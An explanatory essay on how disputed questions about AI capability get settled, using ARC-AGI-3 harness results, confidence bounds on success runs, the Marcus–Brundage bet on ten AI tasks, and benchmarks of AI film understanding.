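# Settling disputed questions about what AI systems can do

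## What makes a question about AI capability hard to settle

People bet, trade and sign contracts on whether an AI system can do a given task, and they often disagree afterwards about the answer. Suppose two people watch an AI system start a video game that is new to it, work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, and finish several levels within an hour. One of them says that the system can learn new video games. The other says that it can't, or at least that the demonstration doesn't prove that it can. They can leave the disagreement unresolved if no money depends on it, but if they have bet on the answer, somebody has to decide who is right.

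That decision is the *resolution* of the question. The *resolver* is the person, panel, organisation, vote or program that makes it. The *resolution criteria* are the written conditions under which the question counts as answered yes or no. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, likens them to a legal contract. *Operationalisation*, which comes earlier, means replacing a loose idea, such as learning, with something people can observe and score, such as taking under three hours to finish six levels of a game released this month. A lot of the trouble starts there, because what people can score never quite matches the idea they had in mind.

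The video game example comes from a bet on ten tasks. Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published it in December 2024 as *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. One task is to learn the basics of "almost any new video game within a few minutes or hours". Others, such as following a film or writing bug-free code, are harder to score. Games make a good first case because so much evidence about them appeared in 2026, most of it from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions that the organisation ARC Prize launched in March.

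### Four kinds of disagreement

The two spectators may disagree about what happened. They may dispute whether the system finished the level or the video cut away, whether an engineer restarted it after a bad run, or whether its training data included the game or a walkthrough of it, a problem testers call *contamination*. Arguing about the meaning of "learn" won't resolve these disputes. They need evidence, such as a complete log, a replay, a witness, or a test on a game too new for the system to have seen. For example, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended.

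They may also accept every line of the log and disagree about the *test conditions*, meaning the prompts, tools, time, money and human help the system had. The *harness*, the software that feeds a model the task and carries out its actions, matters more than newcomers expect. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses, as it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%, and the run cost about $26,000. With a harness that preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, its best score was 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000.

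Newer models' scores still depend on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but with the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Instructions matter as much as software. In *DiG-bench* (2026), a collection of 70 games about discovering hidden rules, Google's Gemini beat 69 games when the testers gave it the rules and 18 when they did not. It is therefore unclear whether the system in the bet may read the manual, given that a person who buys a game usually gets a tutorial. The remedy is to fix the conditions in writing before the test. If it is too late for that, the honest course is to publish both results with labels, as ARC Prize now does, and admit that a question that doesn't specify a harness has no single answer.

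A question is also hard to settle when its threshold is vague. "As well as a person", for example, doesn't specify which people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, counts the actions that first-time players needed and takes the upper median as its human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) reports that ten newcomers tried each game in that study, with a hard cutoff at 30 minutes, and that a game stayed in the set if at least two of them finished every level. Only players who completed a level count towards its baseline. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, not that most people would. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. A model that scores 62.7% is therefore far below the official human baseline but, on a rough comparison across different sets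 of games, above the average human tester. GameWorld, another benchmark that *VISTA* describes, used two computer science graduate students, one a novice and the other a player who had studied the rules and practised. A clear threshold gives a number, names the reference group and states how much time that group had.

People can agree on a test's results and still disagree about what an AI system can do, because they define words like "learning" differently. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with AI agents over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. After a worse attempt, the students reached a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents also repeated themselves more. The best humans did better where success required a new strategy, and the agents did better where it required long sequences of actions or exact calculation.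 Someone who thinks learning means ending up with a high score will interpret these results differently from someone who thinks it means changing course when a plan fails, even though both have read them correctly.

The word "system" is equally ambiguous. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the score to the software around the model. That is an objection if "AI system" means the model alone, but only a description if the term includes the software. Another demonstration would not settle either dispute. It would help for both sides to accept a definition beforehand or, failing that, to agree on a resolver whose reading they will accept.

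Metaculus's rules include part of this distinction. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and *annuls* it when the facts are clear but the wording does not determine the answer. Nobody receives a score in either case. Elsewhere, *voiding* a question usually means that everyone gets their stake back.

### Three senses of "can"

The word "can" makes these questions harder to settle because it may mean that a system has done the task, that it does it reliably, or that it could do it if someone tried to get it to.

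One well-documented success is enough to show that a system "has done it", even if other attempts failed. This is the easiest sense of "can" to prove and usually the least interesting, since one success may be luck.

To say that a model can do something reliably is to make a claim about its success rate, so testing the claim takes many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's stable capability only if the probability of success reaches a set threshold, so as to exclude "lucky guesses". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) also requires the model's average score, taken over many similar questions and phrasings, to stay well above a baseline and to hold up when the prompt is slightly reworded. A test of game playing, for example, would need many different games and more than one set of opening instructions. A single failure also shows very little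 about reliability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may miss an item because the wording was ambiguous or because the scoring program misread its answer.

Marcus and Brundage chose the awkward sense, "could do it if someone tried". Their judges are to ask whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if no system has attempted it. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games show why such a clause might be useful. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that summarises old history where the official harness deletes it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026)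 had the model write each game's mechanics as a program, check the program against what happened on screen, and use it to plan. The model scored 95.35% this way without any change to the model itself, so the original 13.3% was far below the limit of what it could do.

The procedure reran the games that scored below 80 with the model set to think harder, and kept the better result for each. That is fair evidence that the model could reach those scores, and weaker evidence that it would do so reliably. ARC Prize told OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher result doesn't make the official score a mistake, because comparing models is a different measurement from estimating one model's ceiling.

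The main difficulty with asking what an AI system "could" do is proving that it could not. If nobody has made a serious attempt, the lack of a success is weak evidence. If somebody has spent the full budget and failed, a better team might still have succeeded. Parties who choose this sense of the question should therefore write down the budget, who will spend it, and which answer wins if nobody spends it.

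### How much a run of successes proves

When the question is whether a system can do something reliably, success on all *n* tasks it attempts doesn't show that its failure rate is zero. A system that fails occasionally will often complete a short run of tasks without failing.

Call the true failure rate *p*. If the attempts are independent and equally hard, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now ask how large *p* could be before a clean run became a surprise, taking "surprise" to mean a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

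*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Successes, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

A perfect score on a small test rules out less than most people expect. ARC Prize offers 25 of its games to the public, and a system that finished all 25 could still fail about one new game in nine. The mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, as later amended, requires 20 successes out of 20, but a system that achieved this could still have a failure rate of nearly 14%.

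Even these bounds are too favorable to the system, because the assumptions behind them seldom hold. Twenty-five games from one studio resemble each other, so success at one makes success at the next more likely, and 25 successes provide less evidence than they would if the games were independent. The calculation is invalid if a company chooses which run to show or stops testing before the first failure. The bound also covers only tasks like those in the test, so success at any number of puzzle games is little evidence that a system can play "almost any new video game", which would include flight simulators.

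### Letter and spirit

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that better definitions cannot settle disputes about some concepts. People who agree on how to settle whether a picture is painted in oils can still disagree on what would settle whether it is a work of art. Gallie imagined a championship with no points or official judges, in which each team plays in its own style and its supporters call it the champion. Some supporters value speed, others accuracy or spin. Each group has respectable arguments, but no argument can end the contest. We use such concepts to praise an achievement with many parts that people weigh differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it.

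Gallie's examples of essentially contested concepts were art, democracy and the Christian tradition. "Understanding" and "general intelligence" also seem to fit. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and it expects to replace each of its tests as AI improves. On Gallie's account, changing standards are part of such a concept, though critics may call replacing the tests moving the goalposts.

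This is less of a problem for two people with a bet than for philosophers. Gallie also mentions that disputants can agree to follow a proposed meaning rather than go on disagreeing. The two people betting can do this by agreeing on what will count as understanding for their bet, even if they disagree about what understanding is.

The *letter* of a question, what its criteria literally say, can differ from its *spirit*, what the parties meant to find out. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes failures in both directions. One market about a North Korean missile launch had precise criteria that missed the point. It resolved No although the launch took place, because its rules required a confirmation that the US Department of Defense never gave. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured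 animal product for under $100. The point of the bet was clear, but it was unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant. The parties had to bring in an arbiter, who wasn't certain of the answer even after giving it.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend asking if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether a question's criteria were met, a check they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A clairvoyant would struggle to answer "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The guidelines advise breaking such a question into several specific ones. That helps, but somebody still has to decide what the specific answers together imply about the original question.

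How much to leave open in a question's wording is a matter of judgement. Metaculus follows the written text wherever it can, because two careful readers should not face different tests. Gil allows that vaguer criteria with a trusted arbiter may work better where precise ones are likely to miss the point. For AI capability, it seems sensible to specify the record, the test conditions and the threshold precisely, since that is easy to do, and to leave the resolver some discretion over the meaning of the words. A sentence on why the parties are asking helps guide the resolver. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on how to resolve forecasts, recommends such guidance, especially where experts decide.

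Whatever the criteria leave open falls to the resolver, who may be:

- a panel of judges that the parties choose, or that an outsider picks if they cannot agree;
- a tester who runs a fixed test that the parties wrote in advance;
- an outside examiner who already grades people at the same task;
- an organisation that publishes a score or a ranking;
- the staff of the platform that hosts the question;
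- the holders of a cryptocurrency, voting in proportion to what they have committed;
- an expert body or arbitrator that a contract names;
- another AI model.

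## The Marcus–Brundage bet: ten tasks and a panel with wide discretion

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges making the final decision. Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if they can, and Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if they can't. They published the terms on 30 December 2024, about two months after Brundage left OpenAI, where he had advised on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the range and flexibility of human intelligence.

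Brundage stands to lose ten times what he could win. If *p* is the probability that AI passes, he breaks even when 2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Taken at face value, his bet implies that he thought success at least 91% likely. Anyone who puts the chance below 91% should want Marcus's side, so Marcus committed himself to a much weaker claim. The two later added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

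However, both men pledged to donate the money whoever wins, so the bet only determines who picks the charities. The stakes are still ten to one, because Brundage would either lose control of $20,000 or gain control of $2,000. But if he thinks Marcus's charity is nearly as good as his own, he loses almost nothing by being wrong. The 91% is therefore better read as a public statement of confidence than as a betting price.

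### The tasks and the pass mark

The tasks range from things most adults can do to things very few people have ever done. Four of them come from an offer Marcus made to Elon Musk in 2022.

| Task | Level | In the 2022 offer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Yes, in a shorter form |
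| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult | No |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Ordinary adult | No |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Expert | No |
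| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Expert | Yes |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient people | No |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient people | No |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most proficient people | No |
| 10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people | Yes |

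For the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, the system must also work with little or no human involvement.

Only two tasks may fail, so Brundage can't win unless AI passes at least one of the three prize tasks. If it passes just one, it must also pass all seven of the others. This makes 91% a bold figure for his chance of winning. Even if the other seven were certain, and the three prize tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each prize task would need about a 55% chance of success to keep the chance of failing all three near 9% (0.45³ is about 0.09). With a 95% chance for each of the other seven and 50% for each prize task, the chance of eight or more passes is 74%. Even that is generous to Brundage, because the prize tasks aren't independent. A panel that found AI novels flat would probably find AI screenplays flat too.

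The high pass mark also means that a win for Marcus would prove less than a win for Brundage. Both men agree that eight passes would be strong evidence that an AI has general intelligence. But Marcus would still win if a system failed only the prize tasks and matched adults and experts at everything else on the list. A commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post thought the prize tasks verged on superintelligence and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

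### The offer to Elon Musk

In May 2022 Musk told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched him, and others joined in. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that the pool reached $500,000 within days. For Musk to win, AI would have had to meet three of five benchmarks that Marcus compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

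The bet with Brundage reuses four of the five benchmarks. Its text attributes the tasks to proposals Marcus made in 2023 and 2024, but Fortune had printed these four in nearly the same words in June 2022. The Next Web (2022) quoted Marcus tracing the film task to a "comprehension challenge" he had described in The New Yorker in 2014. The bet omits the other benchmark, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks because they didn't want the result to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

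Some wording improved between the 2022 offer and the bet. The offer only required AI to "read novels" and answer questions about them. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that language models could already do this with a much-discussed book like *Les Misérables*, and guessed that Marcus meant a novel nobody had written about yet. The bet specifies new novels and forbids the system from reading reviews.

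Wadhwa and Marcus named no judge, so people who wanted to trade on the benchmarks had to find their own. On Manifold, a website where users trade on predictions with play money, one user opened a market on one of the benchmarks, *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*. Marcus had written "in 2029" without saying whether he meant the start or the end of the year, and the user chose the end. The user also announced that Marcus would have no say in the resolution. By April 2025 traders put the chance of success at 96%, but they were forecasting that user's verdict, not that of anyone Marcus had approved.

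Marcus offered Musk another bet after Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. The investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the wager to $10 million, according to Marcus's letter *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, which lists no tasks.

### What the judges may do

Marcus and Brundage must agree on the judges, who have "broad discretion", may consult anyone they like and may take months to decide. The clause on technical feasibility, which gives a cost guide of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task, is meant to keep AI from failing a task merely because nobody had a reason to build the system. For example, the judges shouldn't count it against Brundage if there is no market for software that identifies when to laugh at a film.

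The clause is sensible, but it is in tension with the sentence that defines the bet, which requires that AI systems "exist" that can perform the tasks. A judge who stresses that sentence will want to see a demonstration, while one who stresses feasibility might accept an argument that a demonstration was feasible. The cost guide is also ambiguous, because $1 million could be the price of building a system that writes screenplays or of each screenplay.

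A separate clause limits how far anyone may tailor a system to one task. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring because people also need to watch films before they can write good screenplays. They rule out ten completely separate systems, and any system so specialized that it serves only one task. They don't say how many systems between one and ten are allowed. If a company takes one general model and trains a separate copy for each task, the judges will have to decide whether that counts as one system or ten.

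After publication Marcus and Brundage clarified two tasks. Biographies and obituaries must now match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries, which is a high standard for a task that is supposed to be judged against an "ordinary adult". The mathematics task, which originally required a system to translate arbitrary proofs, changed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Davis, who had framed it. A system must now correctly translate all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading at most *N* more pages. In June 2026 the page still listed *N* as "TBA".

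No other task has a fixed number of trials. One reader complained that the bet was "open to cherry picking", because a system might write a single legal brief without invented cases by luck. The complaint is fair for legal briefs, because their criteria include no success rate. The criteria for the novel and code tasks include the word "reliably", but no percentage. Another reader noted that 10,000 lines of code could be a simple website or an operating system kernel, and admitted it was hard to specify the difficulty without prescribing the program.

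The judges' discretion works best where a fixed answer key would be unfair. In the comments, one reader believed that the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, which the film never shows, but said that many viewers remain undecided. Another thought the murder so clear that an AI that missed it couldn't be AGI. Marcus told the first reader that nobody expected machines to be magic where filmmakers leave things ambiguous, and that he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side. His answer is reasonable, but he added that he was not a judge, and nothing binds the judges to it.

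### Evidence on the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks

A Pulitzer-calibre book doesn't have to win a Pulitzer, and the prize's schedule makes it hard to rely on the real award. The 2027 prize covers books published in 2026. On the same schedule, a book from 2027 would compete for the 2028 prize, announced months after the bet's deadline. The judges will therefore have to assess quality themselves. One reader suggested giving people books or screenplays they had never read and asking which ones an AI wrote. An AI text would pass if they grouped it with the award-winning human works. This would remove some prejudice against machines, but it tests whether a text seems human, and many books by humans are bad. It would be better to have readers rank unlabelled texts by quality, with recent finalists among them.

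Another problem with the Oscar task is that the Academy gives its writing awards to produced films. A panel comparing an unproduced script with an Oscar winner would have to ignore the acting and directing that helped the winner. The screenwriter Paul Schrader predicted in 2025 that the first AI feature film was two years away. Such a film would be no evidence on this task if a person wrote the script.

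Games provide indirect evidence about AI's creative writing. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checked a set of predictions halfway through the year. The hardest creative prediction was that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into either an original text adventure as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*, with ten hours of play, or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. The forecaster consulted two AI models, and both judged that this had clearly not happened. This is weak evidence about novels, and it predates the models of late 2026, but the one-paragraph limit is a good definition of "little or no human involvement". Some games on sale were advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but the forecaster suspected that most had needed much more human input than a one-paragraph prompt.

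The outcome of these tasks could easily depend on how much human help the judges allow. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had the same problem with a question about an "AI created song", which might mean that AI sang a human composition, drafted lyrics that people rewrote, or generated thousands of loops from which a musician picked two. The commenter's estimates ranged from 80% down to 5%, depending on the judging criteria. It would be similarly unclear whether a novel counts as the AI's work if a person chose the premise, or read 200 drafts and submitted the best one.

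The strongest candidates from 2026 for the Nobel task are in mathematics, where AI systems proved some long-standing conjectures and disproved others. A strict judge could exclude them because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the bet requires "scientific discoveries", and it has a separate mathematics task. A more generous judge could treat "Nobel-caliber" as a measure of importance and accept the solution to a famous problem. The "paradigm-shifting" requirement is harder to meet because a proof often confirms what most mathematicians already believed, though a disproof or a new method may change how they work.

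Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standard for AGI that even a great proof of an existing hypothesis would not meet. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him asking for systems that invent their own hypotheses rather than "just prove existing ones". His examples were coming up with a new Riemann hypothesis, or with relativity from the information Einstein had. In 2025 he thought this was probably three to five years away, which is after the bet's deadline. The judges don't have to adopt his standard, but it helps in assessing human involvement, because someone who gives a model a famous conjecture has done little work but has supplied the question, and a good question can be a large part of a discovery.

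Outside mathematics, a judge might look at AI research itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. That suggests AI does a great deal of useful research, but a general speed-up is not a discovery, and people still direct the work. One of the bet's readers mentioned AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, whose developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The prize went to people for building a specialised tool, so AlphaFold conflicts with both the rule on human involvement and the limit on bespoke systems.

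### Where the bet stands

In June 2026, with 18 months left, the bet's page still named no judges.

Marcus has kept a public tally of the tasks. It is a little stricter than the bet, which doesn't require one system to do everything. Early in 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. In December 2025 he judged in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)", and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, agreed about the tasks but allowed that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension one. In December 2026 Marcus told an audience in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye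 ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026).

Brundage's most relevant statement since the bet is a 2025 forecast, which Taylor also quotes. He expected, "very roughly", something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. That fits his side of the bet, but a system could be superhuman in most respects and still write mediocre novels.

Forecasters have favoured Marcus. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%. By June 2026, Brundage's chance had reached 25% on Manifold, with 120 traders, according to Accrue's market listing, *Manifold Creator*. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss is $14,500, if one ignores the pledge and treats the stakes as ordinary money.

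In January 2025, the same month that traders priced the bet at 25%, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's five original benchmarks before 2030. The bet has an earlier deadline, a higher pass mark and the three prize tasks, and traders also had to guess how strict an unknown panel would be, so the 25% price doesn't mean that they thought little of AI.

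The June price is also old by the standards of AI forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. In November, Lifland and his co-authors forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, 25% looks too low, at least for the research and coding tasks. The effect on the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks is less clear, since success there depends on the judges' taste.

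### What the terms leave out

Wide discretion has advantages here. Nobody in 2024 could have written fair tests for ten such different abilities three years ahead, and a panel can reject a stunt that meets the wording of a task but not its purpose. The low stakes also help, since the charities get their money even if the panel never meets. But Marcus and Brundage gave the judges freedom over the substance of their decisions without settling the procedure for making them.

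Both men must agree on the panel, so each can veto it, and the terms don't provide for a deadlock. The veto matters more as the deadline approaches, because once people can guess the result, the likely loser has a reason to hold out for sympathetic judges and the likely winner has a reason to refuse them. They could avoid this by naming the panel early, or by naming an outsider to choose it if they can't agree.

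The terms also don't say how many judges there will be or how they will vote, which could change the winner. Suppose three judges each assess all ten tasks, and eight tasks get two votes out of three while the other two get none. If the panel decides each task by majority, AI has passed eight and Brundage wins. But those 16 votes could come from one judge who passed AI on six tasks and two who passed it on five each. If each judge instead gave a verdict on the whole bet, all three would decide for Marcus.

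The burden of proof could matter just as much. Suppose that by the end of 2027 AI has clearly passed the seven other tasks, but nobody has made a serious attempt at a Pulitzer-calibre book. Brundage loses if he has to prove success, but he might win if the judges have to estimate what an attempt with $1 million and ten person-weeks would have achieved.

Somebody could run the experiment, but the terms don't say who would pay for it. At the full guide amount, the computing alone for a single task would cost about 45 times the combined stakes, and all ten tasks would take $10 million and about two years of one person's work. Neither man has promised anything like that. The judges will probably have to rely on demonstrations that AI companies and enthusiasts choose to publish, and people seldom publish failed attempts.

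## Testing whether a system understands a film

The film task is first on Marcus and Brundage's list. It is among the easiest to test because anyone can buy a ticket to a new film, and ordinary viewers can answer the same questions as the system. The film must be new to the system, which may not read reviews. The terms don't specify how many films the system must watch, how many mistakes it may make, or whether missing the jokes means failing the whole task.

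### What a judge could observe

| Part of the task | What a judge can check | What remains a matter of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Following plot twists | Whether the system's account of events changes after the twist, and whether it can name the earlier clues | What counts as a twist, and how to read an ending that the film leaves open |
| Knowing when to laugh | Whether the moments it picks match those where viewers laughed | Whether the joke is any good |
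| Summarising without spoilers | Whether the summary reveals anything on a list the parties wrote beforehand | Where the premise ends and the spoilers begin |
| Summarising without inventions | Whether each statement matches the picture or the soundtrack | Whether a bold interpretation, such as "she never loved him", is an invention |
| Answering questions about characters, motives and change | Whether the answer contains the points that most viewers agree on | Which motive matters most |

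A judge can measure whether a system knows when a film is funny, though this looks like the vaguest part of the bet. *SMILE-Next* (2026), a study of laughter in videos, separates detecting a laugh, classifying it and explaining it. Most films have no laughter on the soundtrack, so the system in the bet must instead predict where a viewer would laugh. Ten viewers could press a button whenever something amuses them, and a judge could count a moment as funny if at least five of them pressed it. False alarms have to count against the system, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by marking every line as funny. Scoring an eleventh viewer the same way would show how well a person does, and that score would probably be far from perfect.

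Checking a summary for invented details requires a stricter method than researchers usually use. *LVSum* (2026), a benchmark for video summaries, scores each summary from 1, for many invented details, to 5, if the picture and sound fully support it. That scale works for comparing models, but the bet forbids any invented detail, so a judge has to split the summary into separate statements and check whether any are false.

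Questions about change are the hardest to answer correctly by luck. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how Logan's trust in Wade has evolved by a late scene of *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises at minute 35 that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world. He admits at minute 61 that he isn't sure it can, and at minute 112 Logan sees the agency refuse. A complete answer has to connect all three moments.

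### Why Marcus proposed video

The task goes back to Marcus's reaction to a chatbot called Eugene Goostman. In June 2014, Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges that it was human in a Turing test, in which judges converse by text and guess whether they are talking to a person. Marcus told WKNO FM (2014) that the test was "kind of a gullibility test". Goostman evaded questions. For example, when asked how many legs a millipede has, it answered "just two" and joked about Chernobyl mutants. Marcus later reprinted the exchange in Scientific American.

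A program can hide its ignorance in conversation by joking, but a joke doesn't answer a question about a plot. Marcus therefore proposed testing whether a program could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it. His example on the radio was an episode of *Breaking Bad*. He also wanted the test to use films and books that nobody had yet summarised on the web, according to Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship*. The bet bans reviews for the same reason.

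### Whether the right behaviour is enough

Even if a system does everything in the table, people could still disagree about whether it understands films. The best-known argument against machine understanding is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle concluded that the person doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer running a program doesn't either, since it too only manipulates symbols. Some critics replied that the whole system of person, rules and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not understand the language.

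If Searle is right, no number of correct answers about a film would prove that a system understands it. His critics hold that such answers may be enough evidence, and that people have much the same evidence of each other's understanding.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the modern version of this dispute and concluded that researchers need to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's might differ from a person's. A later reply, *Understanding Understanding* (2024), proposes a framework that people can adapt by choosing the questions, the acceptable answers and the required explanations. It also describes sceptics who dismiss the idea that language models understand anything, and Marcus and Davis, who have collected telltale mistakes as signs that the models don't understand. The second position is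 more useful to someone writing a test, because anyone who infers a lack of understanding from mistakes is treating behaviour as evidence and should be willing to reconsider if the mistakes stop.

The wording of the bet favours judging a system by its behaviour. In the film task, a system must watch, follow, summarise and answer, and the task's wording doesn't include "understand". The bans on reviews and on custom-built systems restrict how a system may reach its answers, but neither requires anyone to examine the system's internal workings. A judge who accepts Searle's argument should still pass a system that performs the task, although "broad discretion" would allow the judge to refuse.

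Some of the worry about mechanism can be tested without deciding whether Searle was right. A system that relies on a remembered plot will fail on a new film, and one that guesses will have trouble explaining its answer. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 800 videos, uses groups of four questions, and in some groups the questions build towards a conclusion. In a group about a faked death, for example, they cover the signs of death, the detail that contradicts them, the purpose of the deception and finally what happened. Once a system gets one wrong, correct answers to later questions in the group don't count. A system that reaches the right conclusion but misses the clues therefore scores badly.

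### How well systems do

The most relevant evidence comes from studies that gave people and AI systems the same questions about whole films. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) used 53 old and mostly obscure films. Annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about each story, one true and one false. The system judges each statement separately and gets credit only if it is right about both, so random guessing scores 25%. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 61 popular films from the early sound era to 1963. Its four-option questions covered plot, symbolism, camera position and what each character knows at a given point.

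Two other studies use open questions, which is closer to the bet. In *Narrative Aligned Long Form Video Question Answering*, Jain, Doshi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model score answers for depth, reasoning and use of evidence. Shaar and colleagues instead listed the claims a complete answer must make and had an AI model check which ones each answer contained.

| Study | Material | People | Best AI result |
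|---|---|---|---|
| Zaranis and colleagues | 53 films, 868 pairs of statements | 84.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.8% |
| Bamman and colleagues | 61 films, 628 four-option questions | 82.0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 61.1% |
| *Video-MME-v2* | 800 videos of about 10 minutes, 3,200 eight-option questions | 90.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 49.4 (grouped score) |
| Jain and colleagues | 88 films, 4,442 open questions | Not tested | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62 out of 100 |
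| Shaar and colleagues | 94 films, 6,327 open questions | Not tested | Qwen3.6, 28% of required claims from video frames and subtitles |

People outscored the models by about 20 points in both studies that compared them on films, but the comparison is rough. In the first study, people watched once, with sound, and answered from memory, while the models received still frames and subtitles. In the second, Bamman and colleagues tested people on only ten of the films, and those people were co-authors of the study who could go back to the film as often as they liked. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of December 2026, so the scores are more useful for designing a test than for judging whether AI would pass one now.

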